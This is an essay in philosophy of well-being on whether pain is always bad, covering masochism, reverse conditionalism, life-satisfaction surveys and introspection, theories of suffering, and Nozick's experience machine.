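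Sumner's objection to Feldman's theory is that someone could be pleased to have pins and needles because the feeling is interesting, without finding it pleasant. Heathwood defends his own version of the theory by replying that wanting a sensation because it is interesting is not an intrinsic desire, since the person can give a reason for it. But someone who says "I want it because it hurts" has also given a reason. By Heathwood's test, her desire would not be intrinsic either, so the pain would not be a pleasure.

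### Whether anyone wants the unpleasantness itself

Mitchell argues that masochists refute theories like Heathwood's, on which a pain is unpleasant because the person wants it to stop. Mitchell's masochist wants pain that really is unpleasant, and a sadist would get no joy from hurting someone with pain asymbolia, who feels pain but isn't bothered by it. But if the masochist does not want the pain to stop, Heathwood's theory implies that it is not unpleasant, and so not what the masochist wanted.

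A defender of the theory could say that the masochist wants the pain to stop, but also wants it to continue for the sake of something else. Mitchell replies that this makes the masochist too much like a dental patient, who puts up with the drill for healthy teeth and does not like that it hurts. Mitchell thinks the best explanation of at least some masochists is that they want an unpleasant experience for its own sake.

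Mitchell confines the argument to sexual masochism and leaves open whether it extends to hot food. Klein (2014), in *The Penumbral Theory of Masochistic Pleasure*, groups whipping, massage, chillies, marathons and tattoos together, and says people find them pleasant "in addition to, and because of, the pain". He rejects the idea that such a pleasure is just a pain inside a larger pleasant experience, because most pleasures have some pain mixed in and few are masochistic.

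Everyone in this debate relies on what people say, but "it hurts", like "pain" in Hare's account, may refer only to a bare sensation. A diner who says a curry hurts, and sends back one that doesn't, may want the burn without wanting anything unpleasant, because the burn may have become pleasant to her.

This explanation fits the curry better than it fits some sexual masochism. A person who wants to be overpowered or humiliated may need the pain to be truly unpleasant, because a pleasant sensation would spoil the effect. But then they want the unpleasantness at least partly for what it contributes to something else, as with the alcohol's sting. The clearer it is that a pain is unpleasant, the harder it is to show that someone likes the unpleasantness for its own sake. A defender of the phenomenal view can use this difficulty against both Bradford and Mitchell.

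Defenders of the phenomenal view also object more generally that Heathwood's theory gets the order of explanation wrong. It seems natural to say that people want a toothache to stop because it is unpleasant, but on his theory it is unpleasant because they want it to stop. Heathwood admits that his answer is less intuitive, but accepts it because he cannot find any single feeling that all pleasures share. Bramble (2013), in *The distinctive feeling theory of pleasure*, argues that there is such a feeling and that an experience's being pleasant just consists in containing it.

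### Conditionalism and felt aversion

Sumner accepts that pains share an unpleasant quality but denies that the quality is bad in itself. He holds a form of *conditionalism*, the theory that pain is bad for someone if and only if, and because, she dislikes it. In Heathwood's theory, by contrast, the attitude determines whether the sensation is unpleasant. A conditionalist can say that the massage is unpleasant throughout but never bad, because the customer doesn't dislike it.

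That is the verdict Bradford wants, but she thinks conditionalism explains ordinary pain badly. When someone burns her hand on a stove, the obvious explanation is that the pain is bad because of how it feels. According to conditionalists, the feeling is neutral and her dislike of it makes it bad. They also have to say that every creature whose pain is bad dislikes it, including newborn babies.

Kahane argues in *Pain, Dislike, and Experience* that someone can accept that undisliked pain is not bad and still hold that pain is bad because of how it feels. On the *felt aversion* theory, the badness lies in how it feels to have a sensation and be averse to it. The aversion is part of the experience, just as the burning is, rather than an outside evaluation of it. The customer feels no aversion to the ache, so nothing in her massage is bad.

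Felt aversion is the easiest of these theories for a defender of the phenomenal view to adopt, but it conflicts with Bradford's description of the massage. If unpleasantness consists in felt aversion, the customer feels no unpleasantness, and Bradford is wrong that she enjoys the unpleasantness. If felt aversion is added to unpleasantness, unpleasantness alone is harmless, and the theory has the same trouble as conditionalism in explaining why a burn is bad.

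### Bradford's reverse conditionalism

Bradford's own theory is *reverse conditionalism*, on which pain is bad because of how it feels, unless the person has an attitude to it, such as welcoming or relishing it, that defeats the badness. Conditionalists instead hold that the feeling itself is neutral and that disliking it makes it bad. Both theories imply that the pain of a burnt hand is bad, but only on Bradford's is it bad because of how it feels. If a creature feels pain and has no attitude to it, the pain is bad on her theory but not on the conditionalist's.

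She treats this as an example of what Moore and Brentano called an organic unity, a whole whose value may differ from the sum of the values of its parts. In her version, the pain changes value when combined with enjoyment. The 16 units of displeasure at the end of the massage are still unpleasant, but they don't make the massage any worse. *Pain's Evils* also argues that the same painful sensation can have different intrinsic values in different contexts, and that some pains are good in the right context.

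Bradford claims only that pain is not bad when someone enjoys it. Hawkins adopts most of Bradford's theory but goes further, arguing that the enjoyment makes the experience good. In *A Painful End for Perfectionism?*, Fletcher criticises a separate theory of Bradford's but grants that some athletic and sexual pains may not be bad for people. Fletcher still insists that some pains certainly are bad.

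### Bramble's and Hawkins's replies

In *Passé Pains*, Bramble gives the most direct reply to Bradford. Bramble argues that if a pain is bad for someone before she welcomes it, then welcoming it looks irrational, because bad things merit dislike. It is hard to see how an irrational attitude could remove the badness.

Bradford could answer that enjoying a pain is not a claim about its value, so it cannot be mistaken in the way a belief can. We don't think that someone who enjoys the bitterness of coffee is wrong about bitterness. But this answer applies only to attitudes like enjoyment. If a person welcomed her pain by judging it to be good, she would be making a claim about its value, and on Bradford's theory that claim would have been false until she made it.

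Hawkins has a related worry about combining Bradford's theory with the idea that things are good or bad for people independently of their attitudes. Suppose a woman fails at a project she has worked on for years and is surprised to find herself pleased. If her pleasure cancels the badness of the failure, then attitudes seem to determine value in general. If it does not, someone has to explain why pain is the exception. Hawkins also asks about extremely intense, long-lasting pain. It is hard to imagine anyone enjoying such pain, but reverse conditionalism implies that it would not be bad for someone who did. Saying that enjoyment can cancel the badness of pain only up to a limit would avoid this result, but any particular limit would seem arbitrary.

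Bramble also objects that Bradford's theory gives no principled reason why an attitude must occur at the same time as a pain to defeat its badness. A man who becomes indifferent today to a pain he had last year cannot make it true that the pain was never bad for him, and the theory needs to explain why.

Bradford's best answer is probably that the pain and the enjoyment make up a single experience, whose value differs from the combined value of its parts. A feeling from last year and an opinion from today are not parts of one experience. This answer would also prevent the woman's opinion on Wednesday from cancelling the value of her evening on Tuesday. But it works only if the attitude that defeats badness is something the person experiences along with the pain, as enjoyment is.

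Bramble proposes that people stop minding certain pains because those pains have already stopped being bad for them. A pain stops being bad when it is "just more of the same", adding nothing qualitatively new to the unpleasantness in the person's life. It is bad for her to have had some pain of that kind during her life, but each instance is not itself bad for her. Frequent flyers, for example, stop minding turbulence because they realise, perhaps without putting it into words, that it no longer matters. People who enjoy icy lakes are excited to find that a pain that used to frighten them has become boring.

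On this theory, the opinion that a familiar pain doesn't matter is correct, but holding that opinion isn't what makes it correct. However, the theory has implications that are very hard to accept. Fredrickson and Kahneman assumed that the eighth and ninth injections in a series each add to the suffering. For Bramble, if they feel exactly like the first seven, they are not bad in themselves. Nor would a hundredth identical migraine be. Bramble says that people who find this incredible are imagining that the later pains cause despair, get worse or prevent pleasures. Those effects do matter, but a migraine without them still seems bad while it lasts. The theory also doesn't explain how someone can love her first hard massage.

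### What can defeat the badness of pain

The word "welcome" can mean enjoying something or approving of it, and a person can do one without the other. Suppose a penitent kneels on sharp stones every night because he believes he deserves to suffer. He hates every minute, but he welcomes the pain in the sense that he approves of it. If approval is enough to stop pain from being bad, then kneeling on the stones is not bad for him, even though it feels exactly as it would to someone forced to do it by a jailer.

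His belief also makes sense only if the pain is bad. He thinks he deserves something bad, so if his approval stopped the pain from being bad, he would no longer be getting what he thinks he deserves. The same would happen with any worse punishment he approved of. A person who believes that suffering is ennobling is in a similar position. She may value it because she thinks it will improve her character, or she may think that bearing it is noble in itself, presumably because it is hard to bear.

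When a person enjoys the ache of a massage, her enjoyment is part of how the massage feels, and it doesn't depend on the ache being bad for her. If enjoyment is the only thing that can defeat the badness of pain, dolorists are wrong to assign every unpleasant feeling a fixed negative value and add up the results. But the value of the massage still depends on how the whole experience feels, so her opinion has not overridden what she feels.

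Hawkins does let opinion override felt experience. In her theory, pain is bad unless the person likes, enjoys or values it, and evaluative beliefs have more authority than liking. Doing something a person likes is good for her unless she believes it is worthless or bad. If the penitent truly valued his pain, it would be good for him. If the woman had believed, while watching television on Tuesday, that it was worthless, her evening would not have been good for her, however much she liked it. But Hawkins says an attitude must occur "at the right time", so the woman's opinion on Wednesday may have come too late.

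The painful massage does not support this ranking. The ache is plausibly not bad for the customer, because she enjoys it. If she believed the ache was valuable without enjoying it, the example would be much less convincing.

Bradford also thinks that being unbothered by a pain can defeat its badness, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that only enjoyment can. Her hands ached from typing as she wrote her paper, but she did not mind. She concluded that she would be no better off without the ache, except that she could type faster.

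That conclusion is an opinion, but it does not seem to determine whether the ache is bad. A colleague whose hands ached equally might accept Bradford's argument and still find the ache distressing. On Bradford's theory, the colleague's ache would be bad because it still bothers the colleague. Bradford's own ache would not become bad if she decided that all pain is bad but kept typing without minding the ache. A dolorist can add that the ache was so slight that Bradford might easily have mistaken a very small badness for none.

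A stronger pain removes that doubt. In the film *Lawrence of Arabia*, which Bramble discusses, Lawrence puts out a match with his fingers without flinching. When a friend tries it and yelps, Lawrence explains that the trick "is not minding that it hurts". If Lawrence feels what his friend feels and has merely resolved not to react, the burn is just as bad for him. If not minding makes the burn less distressing, the burn is less bad for him, but a defender of the phenomenal view can say this is because it feels different.

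## People who call themselves happy while they feel bad

People who enjoy a hard massage know that it hurts, but people may not always know when they feel bad in quieter ways. Suppose a head teacher tells a survey interviewer that he is satisfied with his life, rating it 8 out of 10. He means it, because he loves his family and is proud of his school. But he is tense from the moment he wakes up, his jaw aches by lunchtime, and he snaps at anyone who interrupts him. When his wife asks how his days are, he says they are fine.

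He may be wrong about how his days feel, about how well his life is going, or about both. If the phenomenal view is right and his tension is unpleasant, the tension is bad in itself, whatever he says about it. His life could still deserve an 8 because of the other good things in it, unless hedonism is also true.

### Surveys of satisfaction and of feeling

Researchers usually measure life satisfaction by asking people how satisfied they are with their life overall, on a scale from 0 to 10. In the Happier Lives Institute's paper on life satisfaction, the philosopher Michael Plant points out that people can answer in 30 seconds or less. The Day Reconstruction Method, which measures how people's days feel, takes about 40 minutes. People divide the previous day into episodes and rate how they felt during each one. A researcher who asked only about life satisfaction would learn nothing about the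 head teacher's tension.

In *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being* (2010), Kahneman and Deaton compared how people rated their lives with how they said they had felt. They analysed more than 450,000 responses to a Gallup survey that questioned 1,000 US residents a day in 2008 and 2009. People placed their current life on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best. They also said whether they had experienced feelings such as enjoyment, worry and stress during much of the previous day.

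People who rated their lives higher on the ladder tended to have felt better the day before, but the correlations were all below 0.31. If both measures followed a bell curve with a correlation of 0.31, about 40% of the people who rated their lives above the median would have felt worse than the median the day before. Many of them would still have felt fairly good, since most Americans in the survey reported plenty of enjoyment. One day is an imperfect guide to how someone usually feels, so satisfaction probably matches people's usual feelings better than this figure suggests.

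The two measures were also associated with different circumstances. The table shows the size of each association relative to the association with higher income, which Kahneman and Deaton defined as at least $4,000 a month. A negative number means the circumstance was associated with a worse result.

| Circumstance | Place on the ladder | Happiness, enjoyment and smiling the day before |
|---|---|---|
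| Higher income | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| College degree | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| Weekend | 0.01 | 1.13 |
| Headache the day before | −0.78 | −4.45 |
| No time with friends or family the day before | −0.75 | −7.13 |

Graduates rated their lives more highly than similar people without degrees, but they hardly enjoyed their days more, and they reported more stress. Headaches and solitude may look especially important for feelings because the survey asked about them on the same day as the feelings. Like the head teacher, Americans as a whole rated their lives highly but reported a lot of stress. They ranked ninth of about 150 countries on the ladder and had the fifth-highest level of stress. But they also ranked fifth for happiness, so their days were not simply bad.

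Kahneman and Deaton's best-known finding is that people with higher incomes placed themselves higher on the ladder, even above $120,000 a year, but felt no better once income passed about $75,000. They concluded that a high income "buys life satisfaction but not happiness".

Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000*, found no such limit on feelings. He and Kahneman then worked together to find out why they disagreed, with Barbara Mellers as facilitator. The three reanalysed Killingsworth's data in *Income and emotional well-being* (2023). His study had prompted 33,391 employed American adults on their phones, typically three times a day for several weeks, to rate how they felt at that moment on a continuous scale from very bad to very good.

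On average, happiness kept rising with income, but among the least happy 15 to 20% of people, it levelled off at about $100,000. At the 15th percentile of happiness, a given percentage increase in income was associated with less than a fifth as much extra happiness above $100,000 as below it. At the 30th percentile, the increase was nearly the same above and below $100,000. Killingsworth and colleagues suggest that more income may not relieve the miseries that remain at that level, such as bereavement or clinical depression.

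They also explain the original plateau. With yes-or-no questions, Kahneman and Deaton could identify unhappy people but could not distinguish happy people from very happy ones. People with high incomes already scored 89% of the maximum for positive feelings, so their scores had little room to rise.

Income is therefore weaker evidence of a gap between satisfaction and feeling than it seemed in 2010. *Economic development and emotional well-being*, a study of 33 European countries, found that people in richer countries report better everyday feelings as well as greater satisfaction. It suggests that earlier studies may have missed the link with feelings partly because they measured feelings poorly. But *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness* cites analyses of American and German surveys that found no relationship between income and daily happiness. All these associations are also small. In Killingsworth's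 data, median happiness at household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000 differed by only about five points out of 100.

The joint paper compared people's feelings with their incomes, not with their opinions of their lives, so it does not show that unhappy people with high incomes call themselves satisfied. Kahneman and Deaton's modest correlations are better evidence that people like the head teacher exist, but we can't learn from a correlation whether his 8 or his tension is the better guide to how well he is doing.

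### Whether being satisfied makes a life good

On a *life satisfaction theory* of well-being, a person's life goes well to the extent that they judge it to be going well. This is an attitude view, and the attitude that counts is the person's opinion of their life as a whole. On this theory, the head teacher's tension matters only if it lowers his rating of his life.

Sumner, the best-known defender of such a theory, says that "the subject's point of view on her life is authoritative" about whether it is going well. Plant calls the underlying idea *subjectivism*, the view that you decide what makes your life go well. He illustrates its appeal with an artist who is miserable because she is poor and galleries keep rejecting her work, but who still judges that painting gives her a better life than accountancy would. A hedonist says that she would be better off as a happier accountant, but it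 is puzzling to insist on this when she emphatically denies it. The philosopher Peter Railton says that a theory would have an "intolerably alienated conception of someone's good" if it allowed something to be good for a person without engaging that person at all.

The artist knows that her days are miserable, but the head teacher may not know how tense his are. This difference matters even on Sumner's theory, because Sumner counts a person's satisfaction only if it is *authentic*, meaning informed and the person's own rather than a product of manipulation. If someone is satisfied only because she doesn't know that her partner is unfaithful, her satisfaction is not informed. Similarly, if the head teacher doesn't know how tense his days are and would withdraw his 8 on learning this, his satisfaction does not show that his life is going well.

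In *Can I Get A Little Less Satisfaction, Please?* (2020), an earlier version of his argument, Plant considers someone who says that her well-being consists in happiness and not in whatever she thinks it consists in. A subjectivist and a hedonist agree that happiness is what is good for her, but the subjectivist says this is because she thinks so. If the head teacher shares her opinion, then by his own standard his verdict on his life depends on a factual belief about his days, which may be false. But he may instead learn about his tension and keep his rating of 8. Sumner would then have to accept the rating, while a defender of the phenomenal view would still say that the tension made his days worse.

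Daniel Haybron has two objections to life satisfaction theories. The first is that most people have no settled way of adding up the good and bad things in their lives, so any overall verdict is largely arbitrary. The second is that calling a life satisfactory means it is good enough, which a person may reasonably say of a life that is going badly, because it could be worse. Plant finds neither objection serious. He answers the first by saying that if people have authority over what makes their lives go well, they can add things up however they like. He answers the second by saying that a defender of the theory can ask how well a life is going instead of whether it is good enough.

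That reply works for the theory but not for the usual survey question, which asks people how satisfied they are. The head teacher may have said 8 because his brother is out of work and he feels he has no right to complain. If so, his answer is consistent with having bad days, and we can learn less from it about what he thinks of his life than it seems.

### Deciding that your life is perfect

Plant's own main objection is that subjectivism makes well-being too easy to get. If judging that your life is going as well as possible makes it so, you can reach the highest level of well-being just by deciding that you have, which Plant calls *automaximisation*. He has judged his own life to be going maximally well, in case subjectivism is true, and recommends that readers do the same.

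A subjectivist could require people's judgements to be logically consistent as well as authentic. Plant replies that this excludes very little. Someone could judge that her life is perfect because two is a prime number, or because Paris is the capital of France. She has no false information, and nobody has manipulated her. To rule out her reason, a subjectivist would have to say which things can make a life go well, instead of leaving that to her. Governments that accepted subjectivism could also encourage people to rate their present lives more highly instead of trying to raise incomes or improve health.

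Plant's objection doesn't depend on whether people can change their sincere opinions at will, or on whether he really believes that his life could not be better, which is doubtful. If a woman somehow came to believe sincerely that the location of the French government made her life perfect, subjectivism would imply that her life was perfect.

Plant compares the subjectivist's problem with a question from Plato's *Euthyphro*: do the gods love things because they are good, or are things good because the gods love them? Either a life goes well because the person judges that it does, or the person judges this because it goes well. The head teacher would surely choose the second answer. When he explains his 8, he mentions his family and his school, and he thinks that these, rather than the score he gives, make his life good.

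Plant also argues that the life satisfaction theory is a form of desire theory. Parfit called a desire *global* if it concerns a person's whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. According to Plant, a person can judge how her life is going overall only by comparing it with how she wants it to go overall, so being satisfied with life is the same as having one's global desires fulfilled. A life satisfaction theorist can therefore deny that Parfit's daily drug injections improve a life, because the desire for the next dose is not global. But most animals cannot have global desires, so the theory implies that nothing can be good or bad for a dog, which Plant finds absurd.

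Governments may still have reason to ask about life satisfaction. Plant, who is sympathetic to hedonism, thinks the answers are cheap to collect and probably indicate well-being fairly well, whatever it consists in. He also sees a democratic reason to respect people's own standards, even if following them would not make people better off.

### Values instead of verdicts

Raibley (2013), in *Values, Agency, and Welfare*, also gives authority to a person's own values, but he does not think a judgment about one's life is the right way to express them. A man who is very hard to please may judge his life unsatisfactory even though it is full of love, success and enjoyment. On a life satisfaction theory, his life is going badly, and someone who never takes stock of her life seems to have no level of well-being at all.

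Raibley starts from the theory that it is good for people to realise their values through their own activity, and that the more they care about a value, the more they benefit. To value something, a person has to care about it for its own sake, identify with caring about it, treat it as a reason when deciding what to do, and be emotionally affected by it. Believing that it is worthwhile is not enough. On this theory, running the school well is good for the head teacher if he values it in this way. His 8 may be evidence of that, but does not make it true.

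This avoids automaximisation, or at least makes it much harder, because people can't change what they care about as easily as they can lower their standards to become more satisfied.

The values-based theory also gives more weight than Sumner does to feelings such as the head teacher's tension. Raibley says that many of its defenders count pain and anxiety as directly bad for people. He adds that someone's values may not suit their physical and emotional needs, and he revises the theory so that the fit between them matters. A man who values his work but is tense all day because of it may have values that do not suit him. The theory therefore gives his opinions less authority than Sumner does.

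Most people seem to give feelings considerable weight when they judge someone else's life. For *The Folk Theory of Well-Being*, Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues wrote several versions of a story about a painter called Richard. The versions varied in how he felt throughout his life (happy, sad, or little either way), whether he had wanted to be a painter, and how successful he was. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well Richard's life had gone for him. All three factors affected the ratings, and his feelings had an especially strong effect.

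In the sad version, however, Richard also believes that he never fulfilled his promise. Participants who gave his life a low rating may have been responding to his poor opinion of it as well as to his sadness. A version in which Richard was sad every day but thoroughly satisfied with his life would have been a better test of whether his feelings or his opinion counts for more.

### Moods that people do not notice

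So far the head teacher could know about his tension and discount it. Haybron argues that people may be unaware of such feelings. One of his examples is a refrigerator that whines for so long that nobody hears it, and he thinks moods can go unnoticed in the same way. The head teacher may notice on the first day of the summer holiday that his shoulders have dropped, and only then realise how tense he was all term.

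His relief suggests that the term felt bad but does not prove it. He could be comparing a pleasant morning with an ordinary one that he misremembers as unpleasant. Feldman, who denies that anyone can have an experience without being aware of it, would have to say something like this.

*The experience and meta-awareness of pleasure* distinguishes having an experience from noticing that one is having it. This distinction makes Haybron's position easier to accept. Most readers have reached the bottom of a page and realised that they were thinking about something else. They were conscious of those other thoughts all along, but had not noticed their mind wandering. The head teacher's tension could be like that. He feels it all morning, so Feldman is right that it is part of his conscious experience, but he never has the thought "I am tense".

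Haybron (2022), in *Happiness and the Metaphysics of Affect*, describes a broader theory of happiness that he defended in earlier work, on which being happy consists largely in dispositions, such as a tendency to be in a relaxed or cheerful mood. A review of his book *The Pursuit of Unhappiness* says it is obvious, once somebody points it out, that there is more to happiness than conscious emotional states. On this theory, the head teacher's unhappiness includes how easily he becomes irritated, which he could miss even if he knew exactly what he was feeling at any given moment.

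Skidelsky, in *What can we learn from happiness surveys?*, makes a similar point with Olga in Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin*. After her fiancé's death, Olga is acutely unhappy and might report deep unhappiness in a survey, but her natural cheerfulness soon returns. Skidelsky thinks she would be wrong about how unhappy she is. But she would still be right about how she feels that week. On the phenomenal view, a mistake about a disposition matters only through the feelings the disposition produces, so Olga's case does not show that people misjudge the value of what they are feeling.

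Skidelsky's observations about behaviour are more relevant to the head teacher. We learn to use words like "fear" and "contempt" by connecting them with situations, gestures and actions. A man who says he respects a colleague, but ignores her and puts her down, may have hidden his contempt from himself. The head teacher's aching jaw and snapping are likewise evidence against his report that he feels fine.

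Skidelsky nevertheless thinks most people judge their own happiness reliably. People who rate themselves as happier also smile more often, for example. He compares surveys with thermometers. People trusted the first thermometers because they mostly agreed with the sense of touch, and could then use them to correct it in particular cases, as when the same water feels cold to a hot hand and hot to a cold one. If thermometers had constantly contradicted touch, nobody would have had a reason to believe that they measured temperature. If Skidelsky is right, some people can be like the head teacher, but they cannot be the normal case, or we would have no reason to trust happiness surveys.

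### Schwitzgebel's doubts about introspection

Schwitzgebel (2007), in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, thinks the problem is much more general, and that people make gross mistakes about their current experience even when they are calm, attentive and in no hurry. He describes his wife telling him that he seems angry about having to do the dishes again. He sincerely checks, finds no anger and says so. He concludes that he is wrong, as he usually is in these situations, because his wife reads his face better than he introspects.

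Schwitzgebel finds the same unreliability in people's judgments about their vision. Most people he asks think they see a fairly wide area of their desk clearly at any one moment. To test this, a person can look straight ahead, hold a playing card at arm's length beyond the edge of vision, and move it slowly towards the centre. Most people are surprised by how close to the centre the card must be before they can identify it. Sharp vision covers only one or two degrees, about the width of a thumbnail at arm's length. The card tests what people can see, not what their experience is like, but after attending to the blurry region for a while, most of the people he has talked to decide that their experience was never as clear as they had thought. One of their two opinions must be wrong, even though both are about an experience they have had all their lives.

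During one week of a 2002 seminar, professional philosophers discussed whether thinking has an experience of its own, apart from any accompanying images and feelings. At the end of the week, 17 said yes and 8 said no, even though all of them could examine their own thinking. Schwitzgebel suspects that people trust introspection because nobody can show them they are wrong.

Other sceptics cite experiments in which people fail to see an obvious object, or a change in a scene, because they are attending to something else. The philosopher Rik Peels replies that these experiments either do not involve introspection or do not show that it is unreliable. A person who misses an object is wrong about the scene but may still be right about what her experience of it was like.

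Most of Schwitzgebel's examples concern the structure of experience rather than its valence. A woman may not know whether her joy is in her head or her chest and still know that it is pleasant. His example of the dishes is closer to the head teacher's tension, but the evidence there is the expression on his face. Perhaps he was disposed to be angry and looked angry without feeling it. He finds it implausible that everyone who is wrong about an emotion fails to feel it, and he is probably right, but we can't tell from one such case how often people miss feelings that they have.

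### What this does to direct knowledge of value

Even occasional mistakes of this kind are awkward for philosophers who say we know the value of our feelings directly. Sinhababu's argument relies on introspection to show that pleasure is good. If the head teacher can feel tense all morning without noticing, he can miss something bad in his own experience.

The phenomenal view says that an unpleasant feeling is bad whether or not anyone knows about it, so people's ignorance of their own moods doesn't threaten it. That ignorance even helps the view's defenders with a problem from the television case. The woman remembered her evening accurately, so it was hard to say what she had missed when she denied that it was good. The head teacher's mistake is an ordinary one, because he hasn't noticed that he is tense.

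Defenders of direct knowledge usually answer that people can reliably tell when they feel intense pain or intense pleasure. Someone who has just spilled boiling water on her foot knows that she feels bad. Skidelsky, who argues that people can be wrong about whether they are happy, agrees that nobody can doubt being in pain. Sinhababu noted that Schwitzgebel concedes the point about serious pain, but Schwitzgebel says that using only such cases to judge introspection "rigs the game". People confuse mild pains with itches and tingles, and a football player may sincerely deny that he is hurt.

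Schwitzgebel is right that success with boiling water does not make introspection reliable in general, but the defender may not need it to be. Children can learn what red is from a ripe tomato, and a coat in a dark cupboard can still be red when nobody can see its color. Likewise, if attending to a scald shows someone that unpleasantness is bad, then faint unpleasantness is also bad to some degree, even when she fails to detect it. Mistakes about mild moods are therefore no reason to reject what people learn from agony. This does not settle Carlsmith's question of whether attending to a scald shows anything about value or only how the scald feels.

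The secure cases are much less useful to a hedonist who wants to know how well a life is going. Suppose the head teacher's tension rates −1 on a scale from −10 to 10 and lasts for all 16 of his waking hours. That adds up to 16 point-hours of unpleasantness, compared with 14 for two hours of severe pain at −7. He would certainly notice the pain, but he reports no tension. Since most people spend far more time in mild moods than in agony, the feelings they are worst at detecting could make up most of the total.

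### Whether suffering has to feel bad

Philosophers and doctors are having a similar argument about suffering. *Experientialists* hold that suffering is always an experience. Brady, in *Why We Should Be Experientialists about Suffering* (2025), defines it as an unpleasant feeling together with a current desire not to be having it. *Objectivists* think a person can suffer without feeling it. For Jennifer Corns, suffering is a significant disruption of someone's agency, so a runner whose injury ends her running suffers even if she no longer cares about it. Eleonore Stump says a wrongdoer's life suffers because of the evil he does, even if he feels no pain about it.

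The ordinary use of "suffer" does not settle the matter. People say they suffered a headache, but also a financial loss, which need not feel like anything. Brady accepts this but points out that people also say a shoreline suffers erosion, and no objectivist thinks shorelines suffer in the relevant sense.

*Objective Suffering* (Tate, 2025) says that if suffering is objective, people can be deceived about their own suffering, just as they can be deceived about having a serious illness. If it is subjective, Tate says, it makes no sense to challenge anyone's report of it. The second claim is too strong. Even if suffering is an experience, people could still be wrong about it, because they can have an experience without reporting it correctly. An experientialist who accepts what Haybron says about moods can tell the head teacher that he is suffering and has not noticed.

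Brady's main argument against objectivism uses pain and remorse. In condensed form, it runs:

1. On any objective theory, suffering is whatever undermines some particular good, such as agency or flourishing.
2. So on that theory, nothing that promotes the good can be suffering.
3. In the right circumstances, pain and remorse promote every good that an objectivist could plausibly choose.
4. Pain and remorse of this kind are still suffering.

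It follows that objective theories are false. Brady supports the third premise by saying that pain makes people protect an injury more effectively than a belief about damage does, as Brand's failed leprosy gloves suggest. Similarly, remorse makes people apologise, and it is harder to explain away than the thought of having done wrong. Brady concludes that such pain and remorse are appropriate responses to bad things and are therefore good in themselves.

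Corns can reply that the same thing may disrupt agency in one way and support it in another. For someone who is dangerously obese, hunger disrupts the body's functioning now but may be good for it overall. Brady answers that the good comes from eating less, and that a pill that removed the hunger would be an improvement. This is a fair answer about hunger but a weaker one about remorse, which can keep a man awake and unable to work while it moves him to apologise. Corns counts a significant disruption to any form of agency as suffering, so she can say that he suffers because he cannot work, even though his remorse makes him a better friend. Brady objects that this switches from one good to another mid-argument, but it is hard to see what is wrong with that if the theory recognises several forms of agency from the start.

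Tate rejects the fourth premise instead. When a parent swats a child's hand away from an electrical outlet, the child minds the pain, but Tate does not call it suffering, because it is part of growing up safely. Brady replies that grief can also be part of a good life, yet it is clearly suffering. This seems to refute the idea that nothing useful can be suffering, but it does not show that all suffering is felt, because there may be more than one kind of suffering.

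A defender of the phenomenal view can agree with Brady that remorse is suffering but should not agree that remorse is good in itself. Its unpleasantness is bad, and the effectiveness Brady describes is a reason to value what remorse leads to.

The head teacher may be suffering on Brady's definition, even though he has no opinion about his tension and so no obvious desire for it to stop. Brady allows that babies and animals can want an unpleasant feeling to end, as their behaviour shows, without being able to reflect on it. The same could be true of the head teacher if he paces his office and longs for the bell without knowing why, even if he sincerely denies that he is suffering. If his jaw is clenched but he feels nothing unpleasant, the tension may still damage his teeth, but on the phenomenal view it is not bad in itself.

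## Refusing a more pleasant life in an experience machine

The head teacher may have been wrong about how his days felt. But someone can also know how a life would feel, expect it to be more pleasant than her own, and still turn it down. In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) describes a device that can give you any experience you want. Neuropsychologists stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while you float in a tank with electrodes attached. Nozick asks whether you should plug in for life.

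The philosopher Robert Nozick later changed some details to remove distractions. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, people in the 1974 version come out every two years, and some who refused it said coming out would be depressing. In the 1989 version, you plug in permanently and forget that you chose to. Everyone else can have a machine too, so nobody needs you outside, and the machines are provided by friendly, trustworthy beings from another galaxy.

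Hedonism implies that the machine is better for you if it gives you a better balance of pleasure over pain. Nozick expected most people to refuse, and thought they would be right, because people want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them. Many philosophers considered this a decisive objection to hedonism.

Refusing the machine is a much weaker objection to the phenomenal view, for the same reason that Gloor's refusal of millions of happy years was. Suppose a woman expects 60 units of net pleasure from her real life and 80 from the machine. If she values real friends and real work at more than 20 units, she can refuse the machine and still agree that all 80 units would have been good.

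### Phoebe, who had already said no

Carlsmith tells a story in which someone else makes the choice. Phoebe is a physicist whose current theory may win her a Nobel Prize, and she spends her evenings with a family she loves. She much prefers this life to a somewhat more pleasant one in a machine, where her family would not be conscious and her theories would be false even of the simulated world. After ten leading psychologists declared her to be of sound mind, she signed an online declaration that nobody may put her in an experience machine without her consent. A notarised copy hangs on her front door.

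Phoebe's neighbour Allan has been reading philosophy and now believes that only pleasure and pain matter in themselves. He drugs Phoebe in her sleep, puts her in a machine and leaves an unconscious android in her place. Her family will never notice the difference. Phoebe now has more pleasure and less pain, but Carlsmith says that if she could see where she was, she would be trying to break the glass with her fists. Wendell, who was so sure about the pleasure of his hot bath, lives across the street and can see through walls. He wants to break the tank open with an axe and set her free.

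When a reader refuses Nozick's machine for herself, she may be judging which life would be better for her. Carlsmith says his objection to what Allan did doesn't address that question. Phoebe was entitled to decide whether to enter the machine, and she decided not to. Similarly, a surgeon who operates on a competent patient against her will wrongs her, even if the operation gives her a longer and happier life.

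To separate Phoebe's will from her loss of contact with reality, suppose the form on her door had asked Allan to put her in a machine. She would still lose her family and her physics, and her family would still be living with an android. Someone who cared only about contact with reality should object just as strongly to this version, but most people would probably find the original much worse.

Hedonism justifies Allan's kidnapping of Phoebe only if it is also right to do whatever produces the most value. A hedonist who rejects this second belief can say that Phoebe is better off in the tank but that Allan had no right to put her there. The story is therefore most damaging to *hedonistic utilitarians*, such as Rawlette, who accept both beliefs. But a hedonist who gives Phoebe a right to refuse has to base that right on something other than how she feels, because she feels better in the tank.

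Phoebe is happy in the tank, and if anyone could ask her, she would say that her life was going well. An attitude theorist who counts only a person's current attitudes must therefore agree with Allan. To side with the refusal on her door, the theorist could appeal to Sumner's requirement that satisfaction be informed, since Phoebe no longer knows that her family is simulated. She knew much more about her situation when she refused the machine than she does inside it.

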